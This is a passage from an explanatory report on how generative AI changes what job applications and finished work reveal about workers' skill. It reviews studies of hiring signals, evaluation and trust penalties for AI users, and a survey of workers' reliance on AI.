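Other comparisons of this kind had different results, so AI's effect on junior hiring seems to vary. Meng and Chen cite a Danish study that found no link between AI adoption and job losses among young workers, and another study in which firms that adopted Copilot, an AI assistant, hired more entry-level software engineers.

Employers may also be reluctant to hire because they fear what AI will do next. Klein Teeselink and Carey found that job advertisements in occupations exposed to AI fell further in countries with stricter employment protection. They suggest that firms there do not want to hire people they may soon not need but would find hard to dismiss.

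AI could still be opening specialist work to people who already have jobs. If a BCG consultant can clean customer data with AI, the firm may decide not to hire a junior analyst to do it. Payroll records would continue to list the consultant as a consultant, and no vacancy would appear. AI would then let existing staff do more kinds of work and, for the same reason, make it harder for beginners to get hired.

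## Why finished work now says less about the person who submitted it

Beginners who face fewer junior jobs need employers to notice their ability, and most employers first meet them through a written application. AI makes it easier for unskilled people to write good applications, but it helps skilled people too. Whether employers learn more or less from an application depends largely on which group AI helps more.

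### What makes a signal informative

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how employers can learn from a signal that anyone is free to send. The signal has to take more money, time or effort for unskilled people than for skilled people. In his main example, education, a degree could show ability even if the course taught nothing useful, so long as less able people found it too hard to be worth the trouble.

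Suppose clients hire any freelancer who sends them a good sample analysis, and each contract is worth £300 to the freelancer. The sample takes a trained analyst three hours and an untrained person 30. If both value their time at £20 an hour, the sample costs the analyst £60 and the untrained person £600. Only the analyst gains by producing one, so clients can treat a good sample as evidence of training.

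If AI cuts the work to one hour for both the analyst and the untrained person, both will send a sample, and clients can't use it to tell them apart. But if AI cuts the analyst's time to one hour and the untrained person's to 20, the untrained person would still have to spend £400 worth of time to win £300. Clients could then go on trusting the sample, even though both people could produce it in less time than before.

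Real signals are less clear-cut, because some skilled people do poor work and some unskilled people do good work. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much an employer can still learn. In another invented example, a firm asks 200 candidates, half of them skilled, to write a report. Without AI, 80% of the skilled candidates and 20% of the unskilled ones write a good report. The chance that the author of a good report is skilled is

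(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.80.

If the firm hires everyone who writes a good report, it hires 20 unskilled people and rejects 20 skilled ones. It therefore misjudges 40 of the 200 candidates, or 20%. The table compares this case with two ways AI might change the reports.

| Invented case | Skilled people who write a good report | Unskilled people who write a good report | Chance that the author of a good report is skilled | Chance that the author of a poor report is skilled | Candidates misjudged |
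|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 80% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 20% |
| AI helps the unskilled more | 90% | 70% | 0.56 | 0.25 | 40% |
| AI helps the skilled more | 95% | 25% | 0.79 | 0.06 | 15% |

When AI helps the unskilled more, the firm receives 160 good reports instead of 100 but makes twice as many mistakes. If the firm knows about the AI, it can trust good reports less, but it still can't tell which of them came from skilled people.

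When AI helps skilled workers more than less skilled ones, the firm makes fewer mistakes in judging skill than it did before AI. A good report is about as informative as it used to be, while a poor one is now strong evidence that its author lacks the skill.

### When AI makes employers' judgements worse or better

Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, built a model around this contrast and tested it in experiments. In the model, the quality of a pitch, such as a cover letter, is a simple sum:

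pitch = effort + expertise + AI boost + chance.

The employer sees the pitch, infers the person's expertise from it and pays accordingly. AI improves some people's pitches more than others', and the employer cannot see how much it helped each person.

When AI helps some people more than others, a strong pitch becomes harder to interpret, even if those differences have nothing to do with expertise. The person who wrote it may be an expert or just someone whom AI helped a lot. If AI helped everyone equally, employers could allow for the boost and judge expertise as well as before. AI makes pitches more informative only if it helps one group much more than the other. Experts might gain so much more than non-experts that the wider gap between their pitches outweighs the confusion. In theory, non-experts could instead gain so much that a weak pitch became a sign of expertise, but Cowgill and colleagues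 think this less likely.

In their model, the share of the variation in expertise that an employer can infer from the pitch is

(V + C)² / [V × (V + B + 2C + N)].

V, B and N are the variances of expertise, the AI boost and chance, which measure how much each differs between people. C is the covariance of expertise and the boost, which is positive if experts tend to gain more from AI. In Cowgill and colleagues' example, V and N are 1 and B is 2. The pitch then accounts for half the variation in expertise without AI, but only a quarter with AI if the boost is unrelated to expertise. AI would make the pitch more informative here only if the correlation between expertise and the boost were above about 0.44.

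For the 2023 experiments, the researchers recruited 343 people to write pitches and 801 to judge them. Some of the writers applied for jobs in both data science and management consulting but had worked in only one of those fields. The others were entrepreneurs who pitched one business idea in retail and one in education but had experience in only one of those industries. All the writers first wrote without AI and could then use ChatGPT to rewrite the pitch.

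The judges had experience hiring or investing in the relevant field. Each read eight pitches, knew which ones ChatGPT had helped with, and estimated the chance that the writer had worked in that field.

ChatGPT made the pitches slightly better and more alike, and judges found it harder to tell which writers had experience. Cowgill and colleagues estimate that judges' errors rose by 4 to 9%. The judges' average estimate of the share of writers with experience was 45% with or without ChatGPT, when the true share was about half. Judges were also willing to pay 6 to 9% more for other evidence, such as a background check.

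Judges became less certain. Their errors increased when measured on a logarithmic scale, but their average squared error rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, which could be due to chance.

Even without AI, the judges also learned little from the pitches, so AI could not reduce what they learned by much. Giving every writer a 50% chance of having experience would have produced a squared error of 0.25, which is lower than the judges' error even without AI. Of the writers whom judges thought more than 80% likely to have experience, only 54% had it.

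When writers used AI, judges' errors on the logarithmic measure fell by roughly 16% for writers from countries where English is not the main language and rose by roughly 19% for writers from English-speaking countries. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that people with limited English need to know a field to get much out of ChatGPT. For example, an experienced teacher might know the English names of classroom software and could ask ChatGPT to write about it, while a newcomer to education could not. Fluent speakers can keep asking questions until they sound convincing, even if they don't know the field.

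This is some of the best evidence that AI can help employers recognise skill, though the two groups did not differ significantly on the measure of judges' uncertainty. Nobody in the experiments had much at stake, either. The ChatGPT version was also always a second draft, so some of its improvement may have come from having another try.

### What employers paid for a tailored application

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies hiring on Freelancer.com, a website where businesses post small jobs and freelancers reply with a short proposal and a price. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. Employers have little time to choose. According to Dartmouth Tuck's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin says they receive around 60 applications within a few minutes.

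A freelancer can send every employer the same proposal, but before AI, tailoring one to a job meant reading the description and thinking about it. To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had an AI model score proposals from 0 to 2 on each of nine questions. Five were about tailoring, such as whether the freelancer had read the details and understood the goal. The other four were about general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience.

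The tailoring questions counted double, and a proposal scored zero on them if it nearly copied the freelancer's others. The researchers scaled the total to run from 0 to 18. In a small sample, the AI's marks were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' marks were to each other.

Before ChatGPT, freelancers who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored proposals, even when comparing applications by the same person. Among those who were hired, the ones who had spent longer were more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating. Employers could not see how long anyone had spent, but they could see the tailoring, which seems to have been a sign of care. Most people needed less than two minutes to tailor a proposal.

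Employers' choices suggest that they valued tailored proposals, but less so after ChatGPT's release. Before ChatGPT, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67, when the average bid was about $149. By spring and summer 2024, the equivalent price cut had fallen to $14.85. Both price-cut figures are estimates based on observed hiring decisions.

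Cui, Dias and Ye studied the same website with a simpler measure of tailoring, based on the words a cover letter shares with the job description. They also found that tailored letters won more replies and more work before the site introduced an AI writing tool. The finding that tailoring helped in that period therefore does not depend on using an AI model to score the letters.

In April 2023, a freelancing site introduced a tool that writes a proposal from the job description and the freelancer's profile. In 2024, the tool's proposals averaged 11.9 out of 18 for how well they were tailored to the job, compared with 5.2 for proposals sent before ChatGPT. Among people who used the tool, those who spent longer on their proposals sent less tailored ones. Across the site, tailoring no longer predicted which freelancers would complete a job and get a five-star rating.

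Proposals varied more in how tailored they were after ChatGPT's release than before it, so employers could still see the difference. But employers had less reason to think that this difference showed which freelancers had made an effort.

AI may also have made hiring harder by increasing the number of applications. The average job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, and the share from people who had never won a job on the site rose from about 13% to 21%. If the extra applicants are less skilled, employers have more reason to doubt a good application, even if AI has not changed how well anyone writes. For example, if only a fifth of the invented firm's candidates had been skilled, the chance that a good report came from a skilled person would have been 0.50 without AI.

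### A simulated market without written signals

Galdin and Silbert built a model of the freelance market, fitted it to data from before ChatGPT, and simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing from written proposals. This let them separate the effect of losing that information from other changes. In the simulation, employers choose freelancers by price and by visible facts such as reputation and country.

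In this simulated market, employers hire the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often than before ChatGPT, and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average pay falls by 5%. Employers lose almost nothing overall, because they pay less for the less able people they hire.

These figures come from the model, and nobody has observed such a change in who gets hired. Galdin and Silbert had no direct measure of ability, so they used the model to infer it from how long freelancers spent on their applications and how much they bid. According to these estimates, abler freelancers tend to need higher pay to make a job worthwhile, so when they cannot show their ability, they lose work to people who can charge less. Employers cannot rely on the other information they have, because visible facts such as reputation explain only about 3% of the differences in ability.

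The simulation probably overstates the damage so far, since employers still gave some weight to tailoring in 2024. It also assumes that employers cannot use interviews or tests instead, and leaves out the possibility that AI makes weaker freelancers better at the job itself. If AI now lets them finish a small program that they could not have written in 2021, an employer who hires one by mistake loses less. On the other hand, the simulation leaves out the large increase in applications, which may make choosing harder.

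On the real website, employers seem to have given more weight to reputation. Before ChatGPT, raising a reputation score by one standard deviation was worth as much to a freelancer as cutting their price by about $28, and by 2024 it was worth about $46. This differs from the Upwork study, in which profiles became a weaker guide to demand in fields exposed to AI. If employers rely more on past jobs, newcomers suffer most, because they have no record and their proposals count for less.

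### Better cover letters but no more interviews

Students applying for their first full-time job also have little experience to show, so their cover letters may matter more. In *Labor Market Signals*, accepted by the Journal of Labor Economics in 2026, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues tested whether AI helps such students get interviews.

In spring 2024, 137 students at two Dutch universities had an hour to write a cover letter for an entry-level job at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. Only some could use ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5. Two recruiters from the chosen company marked each letter without knowing that some students had used AI.

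Letters from students who had ChatGPT scored about 0.22 standard deviations higher, a borderline statistically significant difference. The weakest letters improved most. If recruiters had cared only about these scores, they would have found it harder to tell strong applicants from weak ones.

But recruiters were not noticeably more willing to interview the students who had used ChatGPT. They cared most about how clear the letter was and how well the student explained their motivation. ChatGPT mainly improved openings and endings. It did not clearly improve the passages on motivation, although most students who used it had asked for help with those passages. It reduced the rate of language mistakes by 39%, but it used longer words, which made the letters harder to read.

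The study was small and could have missed a modest effect on interviews. GPT-3.5 is also an old model, and a current one might write a more convincing account of a student's motivation if the student gave it some personal details. The part of the letter that recruiters found most useful may therefore be less reliable now than in 2024.

In a second experiment, Abbas Nejad and colleagues showed some of the letters to 401 other recruiters. When they asked one group which letters ChatGPT had helped with, the recruiters were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. Employers who distrust letters written with AI will therefore also discount letters that applicants wrote themselves.

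Another group knew which letters were written without AI, and gave the good ones higher marks than the guessing group did. But the experiment used only 12 letters, four of them from the top third, so the difference may reflect those particular letters more than how recruiters generally judge them.

The researchers also used a model, based partly on the experiment, to estimate how much efficiency would be lost if AI made it harder to match the best candidates with the best firms. The loss could reach 0.8%, though they did not observe firms becoming less productive.

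### When better writing helps employers too

An earlier experiment suggests that help with writing can be harmless or even useful to employers. In *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023) studied 480,948 people who joined a large online labour market in the summer of 2021, before ChatGPT. A random half were given a writing aid as they filled in the profile that would serve as their résumé. The aid underlined mistakes and suggested corrections but did not write the résumé for them.

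About 195,000 of these people completed a profile and had it approved. Employers hired about 3.1% of those without the aid in their first month and 3.3% of those with it, a relative increase of 8%. After the work was finished, employers privately rated both groups at about 8.8 out of 10.

van Inwegen and colleagues compare two explanations of why employers prefer well-written résumés. In the "signaling view", good writing is a sign of ability. The aid would then have hidden the difference between strong and weak candidates, and employers should have been disappointed with some of the people they hired. In the "clarity view", good writing makes it easier to see what a candidate can do, so a writing aid helps employers choose. The ratings fit the clarity view better.

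They are not conclusive, though, because only about 7% of the people hired with the aid would not have found work without it. If employers had rated these extra hires a full point lower than the rest, the group's average would have fallen by less than a tenth of a point, too little for the experiment to detect. The researchers can fairly confidently rule out a drop of about 2.3 points among the extra hires, but not a moderate one.

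The experiment also gave the aid to only some of the people competing for work. Wiles and Horton (2024), in *Early insights into the labor market effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, caution that studies like this show what happens when one person starts using AI while others do not. Some of the extra hires may have displaced other applicants, and the advantage could shrink once everyone has the same aid.

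### Writing as a skill, a clue or an obstacle

The résumé experiment and the Freelancer.com study can both be right, because the role of writing differs between jobs. Clients hire copywriters for their writing skill. If AI wrote the sample, the client learns little about how well the copywriter writes alone. But if the copywriter will also use AI on the job, the sample may still show what the client needs to know.

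Employers hiring a programmer on Freelancer.com don't usually care about the freelancer's prose, but a tailored proposal used to be a sign that the freelancer would do the work carefully. AI has made it a weaker sign, because people can now send a tailored proposal without taking care over it.

A good programmer who struggles with English may write a résumé so clumsy that an employer cannot tell what the programmer has done. Correcting the language then reveals skill that was already there. In the invented example, more of the skilled people would write a good report while the unskilled would do no better, so the firm would make fewer mistakes.

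Writing was more likely to be an obstacle in the résumé experiment than in the cover-letter study. Over 80% of the people who completed a résumé came from countries where English is not the native language. Abbas Nejad and colleagues report an error rate of 8% for résumés written without the aid, compared with 2.8% for letters their own students wrote without ChatGPT. However, although the aid improved spelling most for people from non-English-speaking countries, it did not clearly improve their chances of being hired more than other people's. These estimates are rough, but they leave some doubt about whether removing a language barrier explains the extra hires.

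The kind of help also matters. A chatbot can supply the content of an application, which a spelling aid leaves to the applicant. Before ChatGPT, employers on Freelancer.com valued tailored proposals but showed no clear willingness to pay for a proposal's general quality, so a tool that only corrected spelling would have left the information they relied on intact.

Employers can also judge more than one thing from the same document. A consultant's cover letter is a sample of their writing and gives some indication of their motivation. For some applicants, it is also a test of English that has little to do with consulting. This may be why, in the experiments by Cowgill and colleagues, ChatGPT increased judges' errors about some groups of writers and reduced them for others.

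### Judging current staff

All of these studies concern people the employer barely knows. A manager usually sees many pieces of work from the same employee, which should make up for learning less from each one. At the invented firm, one good report without AI raised the chance that its author was skilled from 0.50 to 0.80. If AI helps the unskilled more, as in the table's second case, the firm needs six good reports in a row to be as confident.

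Even this assumes that each report is a separate test. If the same AI helps with every report and the reports are much alike, an unskilled employee who can produce one good report can probably produce six. The manager therefore learns little from the sixth report after seeing the first, and would learn more by giving the employee a new kind of problem.

Managers also have evidence that someone reading an application lacks. They can ask how an employee reached a conclusion, watch them deal with a client's objection and find out months later whether their forecast was right. Employees have more to lose than applicants from pretending to have expertise. Cowgill and colleagues note that their model leaves out the threat of punishment for poor work later, which might discourage people from doing so.

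Employers use a job application mostly to predict someone's future work, whereas an employee's report is useful in itself. If the report shows less about the employee's skill, that matters mainly when a manager is deciding whether to promote them or let them work unsupervised.

A manager who sits with a small team has more of this other evidence, because they see who gets stuck and who helps the others, but one who runs a large remote team and sees little except finished files is in much the same position as an employer on Freelancer.com.

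## How managers judge people they know have used AI

A manager who knows that an employee wrote a report with AI has to decide how much of the report's quality to credit to the employee. Psychologists call an explanation of someone's behaviour or results an attribution. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024) point out in *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* that AI makes attributions ambiguous because people who use it need less ability and effort to get the same result.

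A manager who knows that an employee used AI to write a report might credit the report to the AI and learn nothing from it about the employee. Or the manager might think worse of the employee. The manager might suspect that the employee could not have written the report alone (low ability), didn't want to make the effort (low effort), or is passing off the AI's work as their own or claiming hours they did not work (dishonesty).

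A manager can credit the AI for a good report without thinking worse of the employee. At the invented firm, a good report written without AI raised the manager's estimate of the chance that its author was skilled from 0.50 to 0.80. If AI can write a good report for anyone, the manager should go back to 0.50, the estimate before reading the report, on learning that the author used it.

A manager will put the chance that an AI user is skilled below 0.50 only if they believe unskilled people are more likely to use AI. Suppose 60% of unskilled people and 40% of skilled people use it. Among 100 of each, 60 unskilled and 40 skilled people would use AI, so the chance that a user is skilled would be 0.40.

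An evaluation penalty is a lower rating, less trust or less pay for someone because they used AI, when the work is the same or the evaluator has not seen it. Any of these conclusions could lead an evaluator to impose one, so finding a penalty does not show the reason for it.

### Trust in an employee's report of their time

Samuel Meyers, Yochanan Bigman and Roman Briker examined trust in six studies published in *The Leadership Quarterly* in 2026, most of which used economic games with real money. *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job* (Dolan, 2026) describes the main game, "rely-or-verify".

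The researchers first asked workers for a post to advertise a university's research platform on social media. Workers could write it themselves or get it any other way they liked, and afterwards they stated how long it had taken them. Commercial detection software classified each post as written by the worker, generated by AI or copied from someone else.

Other people then acted as supervisors. They were told how the software had classified a worker's post but did not see the post itself. They could rely on the worker's report of the time spent or pay to verify it.

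| Supervisor's choice | If the worker reported honestly | If the worker exaggerated |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on the report | Supervisor gets $1.50, worker gets $0.75 | Supervisor gets nothing, worker gets up to $1.50 |
| Verify the report | Supervisor gets $1.00 | Supervisor gets $1.00 |

If p is the chance that the report is honest, a supervisor who relies on it earns $1.50 × p on average. This is more than the certain $1.00 only if p is above two-thirds.

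In the first study, 392 full-time managers took the role of the supervisor. The estimated probability that they would rely on the report was 68% if the worker had written the post, 24% if AI had generated it and 11% if the worker had copied it.

A small difference in belief can reverse a manager's decision when it crosses the two-thirds mark, so these figures do not mean that managers thought AI users were nearly three times as likely to lie. For example, a manager might think that 70% of people who write their own posts report their time honestly, and that 60% of AI users do. If the manager cares only about average earnings, they will rely on everyone in the first group and check everyone in the second.

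The managers were also judging a claim about time, without seeing the work, so the result is better evidence about trust than about skill. The drop in trust remained when the researchers accounted for how competent and professional the managers thought the worker was, so a low opinion of the worker's ability does not seem to explain it.

Some suspicion may have been reasonable. A worker who produced a post in one minute with AI could claim to have spent 15, while someone who spent 15 minutes writing had less room to exaggerate. Managers also learned about the AI use from detection software, not from the worker. That may have made the worker seem to have been hiding something, even though workers were free to choose how to write the post.

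In the later studies, supervisors who used AI themselves still trusted AI users less, and the importance of the task made no difference. Blizovsky (2026) reports in *Using Artificial Intelligence at Work Harms Managers' Trust*, an article in Hebrew, that permission to use AI did not remove this penalty either. Only explicit encouragement from the organisation shrank the penalty until it was no longer statistically significant, though a small one could remain. Tangermann (2026) writes in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* that AI users lose trust even where employers encourage AI, but the two more detailed accounts contradict this.

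Encouragement may help more than permission because it changes who uses AI. A manager may still think that conscientious people choose not to use AI when the rules merely allow it, but those people will use it too if the company asks everyone to.

The sixth study, a field study of academic supervisors who assessed real work by graduate students, suggests that the loss of trust also occurs outside games between strangers. However, students who use AI may differ from other students in ways that also affect how much their supervisors trust them.

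### Ratings of ability and effort

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) examines what people infer about an AI user's ability and effort. The researchers ran four experiments involving more than 4,400 people, according to *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025).

In the first experiment, people who imagined using AI at work expected others to see them as lazier and less competent than if they had used another tool. In the second, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had received help from AI, help from another source such as a colleague, or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than employees in either of the other groups.

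Help from an AI counted against the employee more than help from a colleague did. This suggests that readers thought worse of the employee as well as crediting the result to whoever helped, since that credit alone should have had the same effect in both cases. They may have assumed that a colleague gives advice while an AI does the whole task. That would be a reason to doubt the employee's ability, but the descriptions included no finished work from which readers could judge that ability.

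The third experiment tested whether such opinions affect hiring. The researchers had 801 people complete a visual task and report how often they used AI. Another 1,718 people then acted as hiring managers and chose between candidates who used AI every day and those who never did. The managers' pay depended on how well the chosen candidate had done.

Managers who did not use AI tended to choose candidates who didn't use it either, while managers who often used AI were more likely to choose candidates who used it daily. Whether AI users were better or worse at the visual task did not depend on who was hiring, so the two groups of managers can't both have been picking the better candidates. At least some managers therefore relied on a mistaken belief about what AI use shows.

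In the fourth experiment, 1,006 people judged candidates for either a manual task, such as writing notes by hand, or a digital one, such as sending personalised emails. Evaluators who did not use AI were more likely to see AI users as lazy and less suited to the job, especially for the manual task. For the digital task, evaluators thought AI users were slightly better suited than other candidates.

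This makes sense if evaluators treat AI skill as a qualification when a job calls for it. Being able to use AI doesn't help someone write notes by hand, but it shouldn't make them worse at it, so people who marked AI users down for that task were probably assuming something about the users' character.

Judgements also depend on what the AI is used for. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that people who used AI for personal messages seemed less caring, less trustworthy and lazier, even when they finished the message themselves and were open about using AI. People objected far less to AI for writing code or organising schedules. A personal message is partly meant to show the sender's effort, which few people care about in a schedule.

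### Whether managers who use AI judge differently

Reif and colleagues found that evaluators who used AI judged other users more kindly, but Meyers and colleagues found that supervisors who used it still trusted other users less. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* also reports that frequent users lose trust in people who disclose that they used AI.

These results may differ because the evaluators were judging different things. Reif's hiring managers had to predict who would perform well, and managers who use AI themselves may know from experience that capable people use it. Supervisors in the rely-or-verify game had to decide whether to believe a worker's claim about time. A supervisor's experience with AI would not necessarily help the worker there, because the supervisor would know how quickly AI can produce a post.

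Managers are also using AI more themselves. Gallup found that 36% of managers used it frequently in the second quarter of 2026, up from 15% in 2023. Among leaders, the figure rose from 17% to 51% over the same period. If unfamiliarity with AI causes much of the penalty in hiring, that penalty should now be smaller than when Reif and colleagues ran their experiments. But most managers still don't use AI frequently, and familiarity may do little to restore trust.

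The evaluators in Reif's experiments knew almost nothing about the people they judged. A manager who has watched someone work hard for years may not think less of that person on learning that they now use AI. Reif told Dolan that the penalty could be weaker in such a case, but the experiments did not test this.

### Different ratings for identical code

People still rate AI users as less competent when they can see the work. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, asked engineers to review computer code and rate the engineer who had supposedly written it. Everyone saw the same code, but only some reviewers were told that its author had used AI. Those reviewers rated the author's competence 9% lower on average than the others did. The penalty was larger when the supposed author was a woman or an older worker.

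The 9% difference does not prove that the reviewers were biased. They were rating a person, and good code is weaker evidence of someone's competence if AI may have written it. A reviewer applying Bayes' rule would therefore often give a lower rating, even for identical work. A lower rating of the code itself would be harder to defend.

The larger penalty for women and older workers is more troubling. Reviewers may rely more on stereotypes when the work is weaker evidence of skill. Suppose that before seeing any work, a reviewer assumes 50% of male engineers and 40% of female engineers are skilled. If the code is as informative as a good report written without AI at the invented firm, the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the engineer is skilled rises to 80% for a man and 73% for a woman.

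Suppose the reviewer then learns that AI was involved and decides that the code shows nothing about its author. The estimates fall back to 0.50 for the man and 0.40 for the woman. Hers falls by 45% and his by 38%, although the reviewer has treated the news about AI the same way for both. The reviewer was already prejudiced, but good work had partly made up for it.

Reif and colleagues, by contrast, found no difference by age, sex or occupation, although they varied all three across 384 versions of their experiment. The result may depend on the field. Software engineers are mostly men, so reviewers may have had stronger stereotypes about who is good at the job than people who read about employees in many occupations.

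### Lower pay for AI users

*The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 studies with 4,956 participants, who consistently gave lower pay to workers who used AI. They also did this when setting real rather than hypothetical pay for gig workers, who do small jobs for a fee.

An earlier version of the research, *People Reduce Workers' Compensation for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), found that people paid workers less for using AI even when the quality of the work was held constant, so poorer work does not explain the lower pay.

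Two beliefs help to explain it. Participants thought that AI users had made less effort and had less "agency", meaning that they had made less of the main intellectual or creative contribution. Seeing less agency in the worker is close to crediting the result to the tool. Someone can hold either belief without thinking that the worker lacks ability. For example, a client may know that a designer draws well and still object to paying full price for a picture that AI drew.

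Workers who kept control of the main creative part of a task recovered most of the lost pay. For instance, a designer might invent a logo and have AI resize it for different products, rather than the reverse. Resizing by hand could take more of the designer's time, but inventing the logo leaves the designer responsible for what the client mainly wanted.

Whether it is reasonable to pay less depends on what the payment is for. If a client pays by the hour and AI halves the hours, the bill should fall. If the client agreed to pay £500 for a finished logo and received a good one, the hours don't matter. The client might still offer £300 next time because AI has made logos easier to get elsewhere, but that would not be a judgement of this designer's skill or honesty.

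Kim and colleagues found that contracts could also reduce the penalty by ruling out pay cuts. Without this protection, workers who use AI to finish sooner may earn less, which gives them a reason to work more slowly or keep quiet about using AI.

### Evaluators who gain by being accurate

Opinions about laziness are hard to call right or wrong, so it is easier to look for bias when evaluators are paid for accurately predicting something specific.

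For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American freelancers to sort 50 blurry images into categories such as bears, boats and bottles. After each choice, they saw a recommendation from an AI system that was right 85% of the time and could switch to its answer. The system was not generative, but using it raised the same question of how much credit a worker deserves for taking good advice.

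Later, 93 of the freelancers rated profiles of 20 others who were returning to do the same task with the same AI. Each profile gave the person's final accuracy and how often they had switched to the AI's answer. The raters had a financial incentive to give higher scores to people who would do well in the second session.

Raters added about one point to a person's score out of 100 for each percentage point of accuracy, and took off 0.36 points for each percentage point of switching to the AI's answer. Switching three more times therefore lowered a score slightly more than getting one more answer wrong. Of the 70 raters who clearly took switching into account, 69 marked people down for it. Switching less put some people above others who were 10 percentage points more accurate.

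This penalty is hard to justify, because the accuracy figure already included any mistakes people made by following the AI. The AI was also more accurate than any of the freelancers alone, and they would have it again in the second session. A penalty would make sense only if people who switched often did worse in that session than expected from their earlier accuracy, and nothing about the task makes that likely.

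The penalty can also lead to worse work. Freelancers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when this was private, but in only 26.2% when they knew that a human resources specialist would see how often they switched. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. The freelancers turned down good advice even though the specialist could also see their accuracy and was supposed to judge only how accurate they would be next time.

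The raters in this experiment were fellow freelancers, not managers, and an experienced manager might have paid more attention to accuracy. But professionals seem to make similar judgements about one another. Almog cites a study by Yang and colleagues in which physicians thought that peers who relied on generative AI had weaker clinical skills.

### Employers who reward AI skill

Some employers ask for AI skills even when they advertise entry-level jobs. In experiments by Reif and colleagues, frequent AI users were more likely to hire other users, and evaluators slightly preferred AI users for digital work.

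Many workers seem to think their employer will reward AI use. In *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026), a survey by the human resources association SHRM, 45% of early-career workers reported pressure to use AI. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reports that employees exaggerate how much AI has helped them and use it even when it slows them down.

This is evidence of what workers think their bosses want, which may differ from what gets people promoted. Job advertisements are similarly weak evidence, because they show what employers ask of applicants but not what they later pay for. WorldatWork, an association for people who manage pay and benefits, advises on how managers can recognise and reward AI skills. But it also reports that AI users risk lower pay and missed promotions, especially if their leaders don't regularly use AI.

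A company can contradict itself about AI without anyone there noticing. Its recruiters may ask for AI skills because senior management wants them, while a manager in another department marks down an analyst for using AI on a report.

It makes sense for employers to reward AI skill in jobs where people will have AI. Anand and Idan describe differences in the ability to use AI as a new source of inequality between workers, so an employer can gain by finding the people who are good at it. But frequent use is a poor measure of that ability, since the students who used AI most in daily life were slightly worse at building apps with it. An employer who rewards frequent use may encourage more of the showing off that Hale describes without getting any more skill.

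Employers can judge the result and ignore how someone produced it. *Inspired or entitled?*, a study of how people respond to colleagues' work with AI, argues that knowing who uses AI will reveal less as the tools become standard. Its findings suggest that colleagues also respond to the quality of the AI-assisted work. Their response depends partly on how closely their own tasks are linked to it. A salesperson who needs a colleague's price list may be glad to get a correct one early, but someone competing with that colleague for a bonus may be less pleased.

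Judging by results does not always favour AI users. In the SHRM survey, 44% of workers who used AI described their own output as "AI slop", meaning careless, low-quality material made with AI. Tangermann describes a chief executive who banned AI-written internal messages after receiving too many of them. A manager with that experience has some reason to expect poor work from the next person who uses AI, but not after reading the work and finding it good.

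### When a lower rating is reasonable

How a manager should rate someone who used AI depends on the decision the rating is for. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and people's abilities, warns that performing well with AI does not show that someone has kept the underlying skill. A manager choosing someone to check the AI's work should therefore give less weight to reports the candidate wrote with AI. But this is no reason to cut a bonus for those reports if they were correct and useful.

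A manager needs more evidence to justify thinking worse of someone's ability because they use AI. In the earlier example, the manager was right to lower the estimate from 0.50 to 0.40 because 60% of unskilled people used AI and only 40% of skilled people did. If those figures rise to 95% and 90%, the estimate should be about 0.49, and a manager learns almost nothing about someone's ability from knowing that they use AI. A manager who formed an opinion of AI users when they were rare may be slow to notice this change.

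Managers may also be wrong about who uses AI most. Gallup found that leaders are about twice as likely as staff without management duties to use it frequently. Seniority is an imperfect guide to skill, but this finding does not fit the idea that AI is mainly for people who cannot do their work without it.

AI usually saves effort on a task, so a manager can reasonably assume that an employee who used it spent less time on that task. Whether the employee is lazy depends on what they did with the time saved. An analyst who saves two hours on a report and spends them checking the figures against last year's accounts is working as hard as before. Reif suspects that evaluators make assumptions about how AI users spend the time they save, which could explain why evaluators see these users as less motivated even when AI made them more productive.

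AI use alone is poor evidence of dishonesty. A manager has good reason to distrust someone who broke a rule against AI, said they had worked without it or billed for hours they did not work. A manager who distrusts a worker when none of these things happened is treating a legitimate choice of tool as a lie. This is also true if the worker did not mention using AI, provided the company has never asked employees to disclose it.

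A company could check whether its managers judge AI users fairly by comparing their ratings with employees' later performance. If employees who were marked down for using AI go on to make more mistakes than their colleagues when unsupervised, the low ratings had some basis. If they do as well as everyone else, the company has been passing over good people for promotion. The company would need to give both groups similar work, because a manager who distrusts AI users may give them only easy tasks, which don't show how skilled they are.

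## What workers report about their reliance on AI, and what they tell employers

A manager who sees only finished work depends on employees to say how much of it they could have done without AI. In September 2026 Use.AI, which sells a single subscription to several companies' AI models, published a survey of 9,684 working adults in the US, the UK, Canada, the EU and Latin America. Mealha gives these results:

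| What workers said | Share |
|---|---|
| They had used AI for work they could not have done independently | 64% |
| AI had made them appear more experienced than they were | 52% |
| AI had helped them take on responsibilities they did not yet feel qualified for | 43% |
| They had submitted AI-assisted work without mentioning the AI | 39% |
| They would struggle with parts of their job without AI | 35% |
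| They had accepted praise for work that AI substantially produced | 30% |
| They worried that their employer thought them more capable than they were | about 25% |
| AI-assisted work had contributed to a promotion | 19% |

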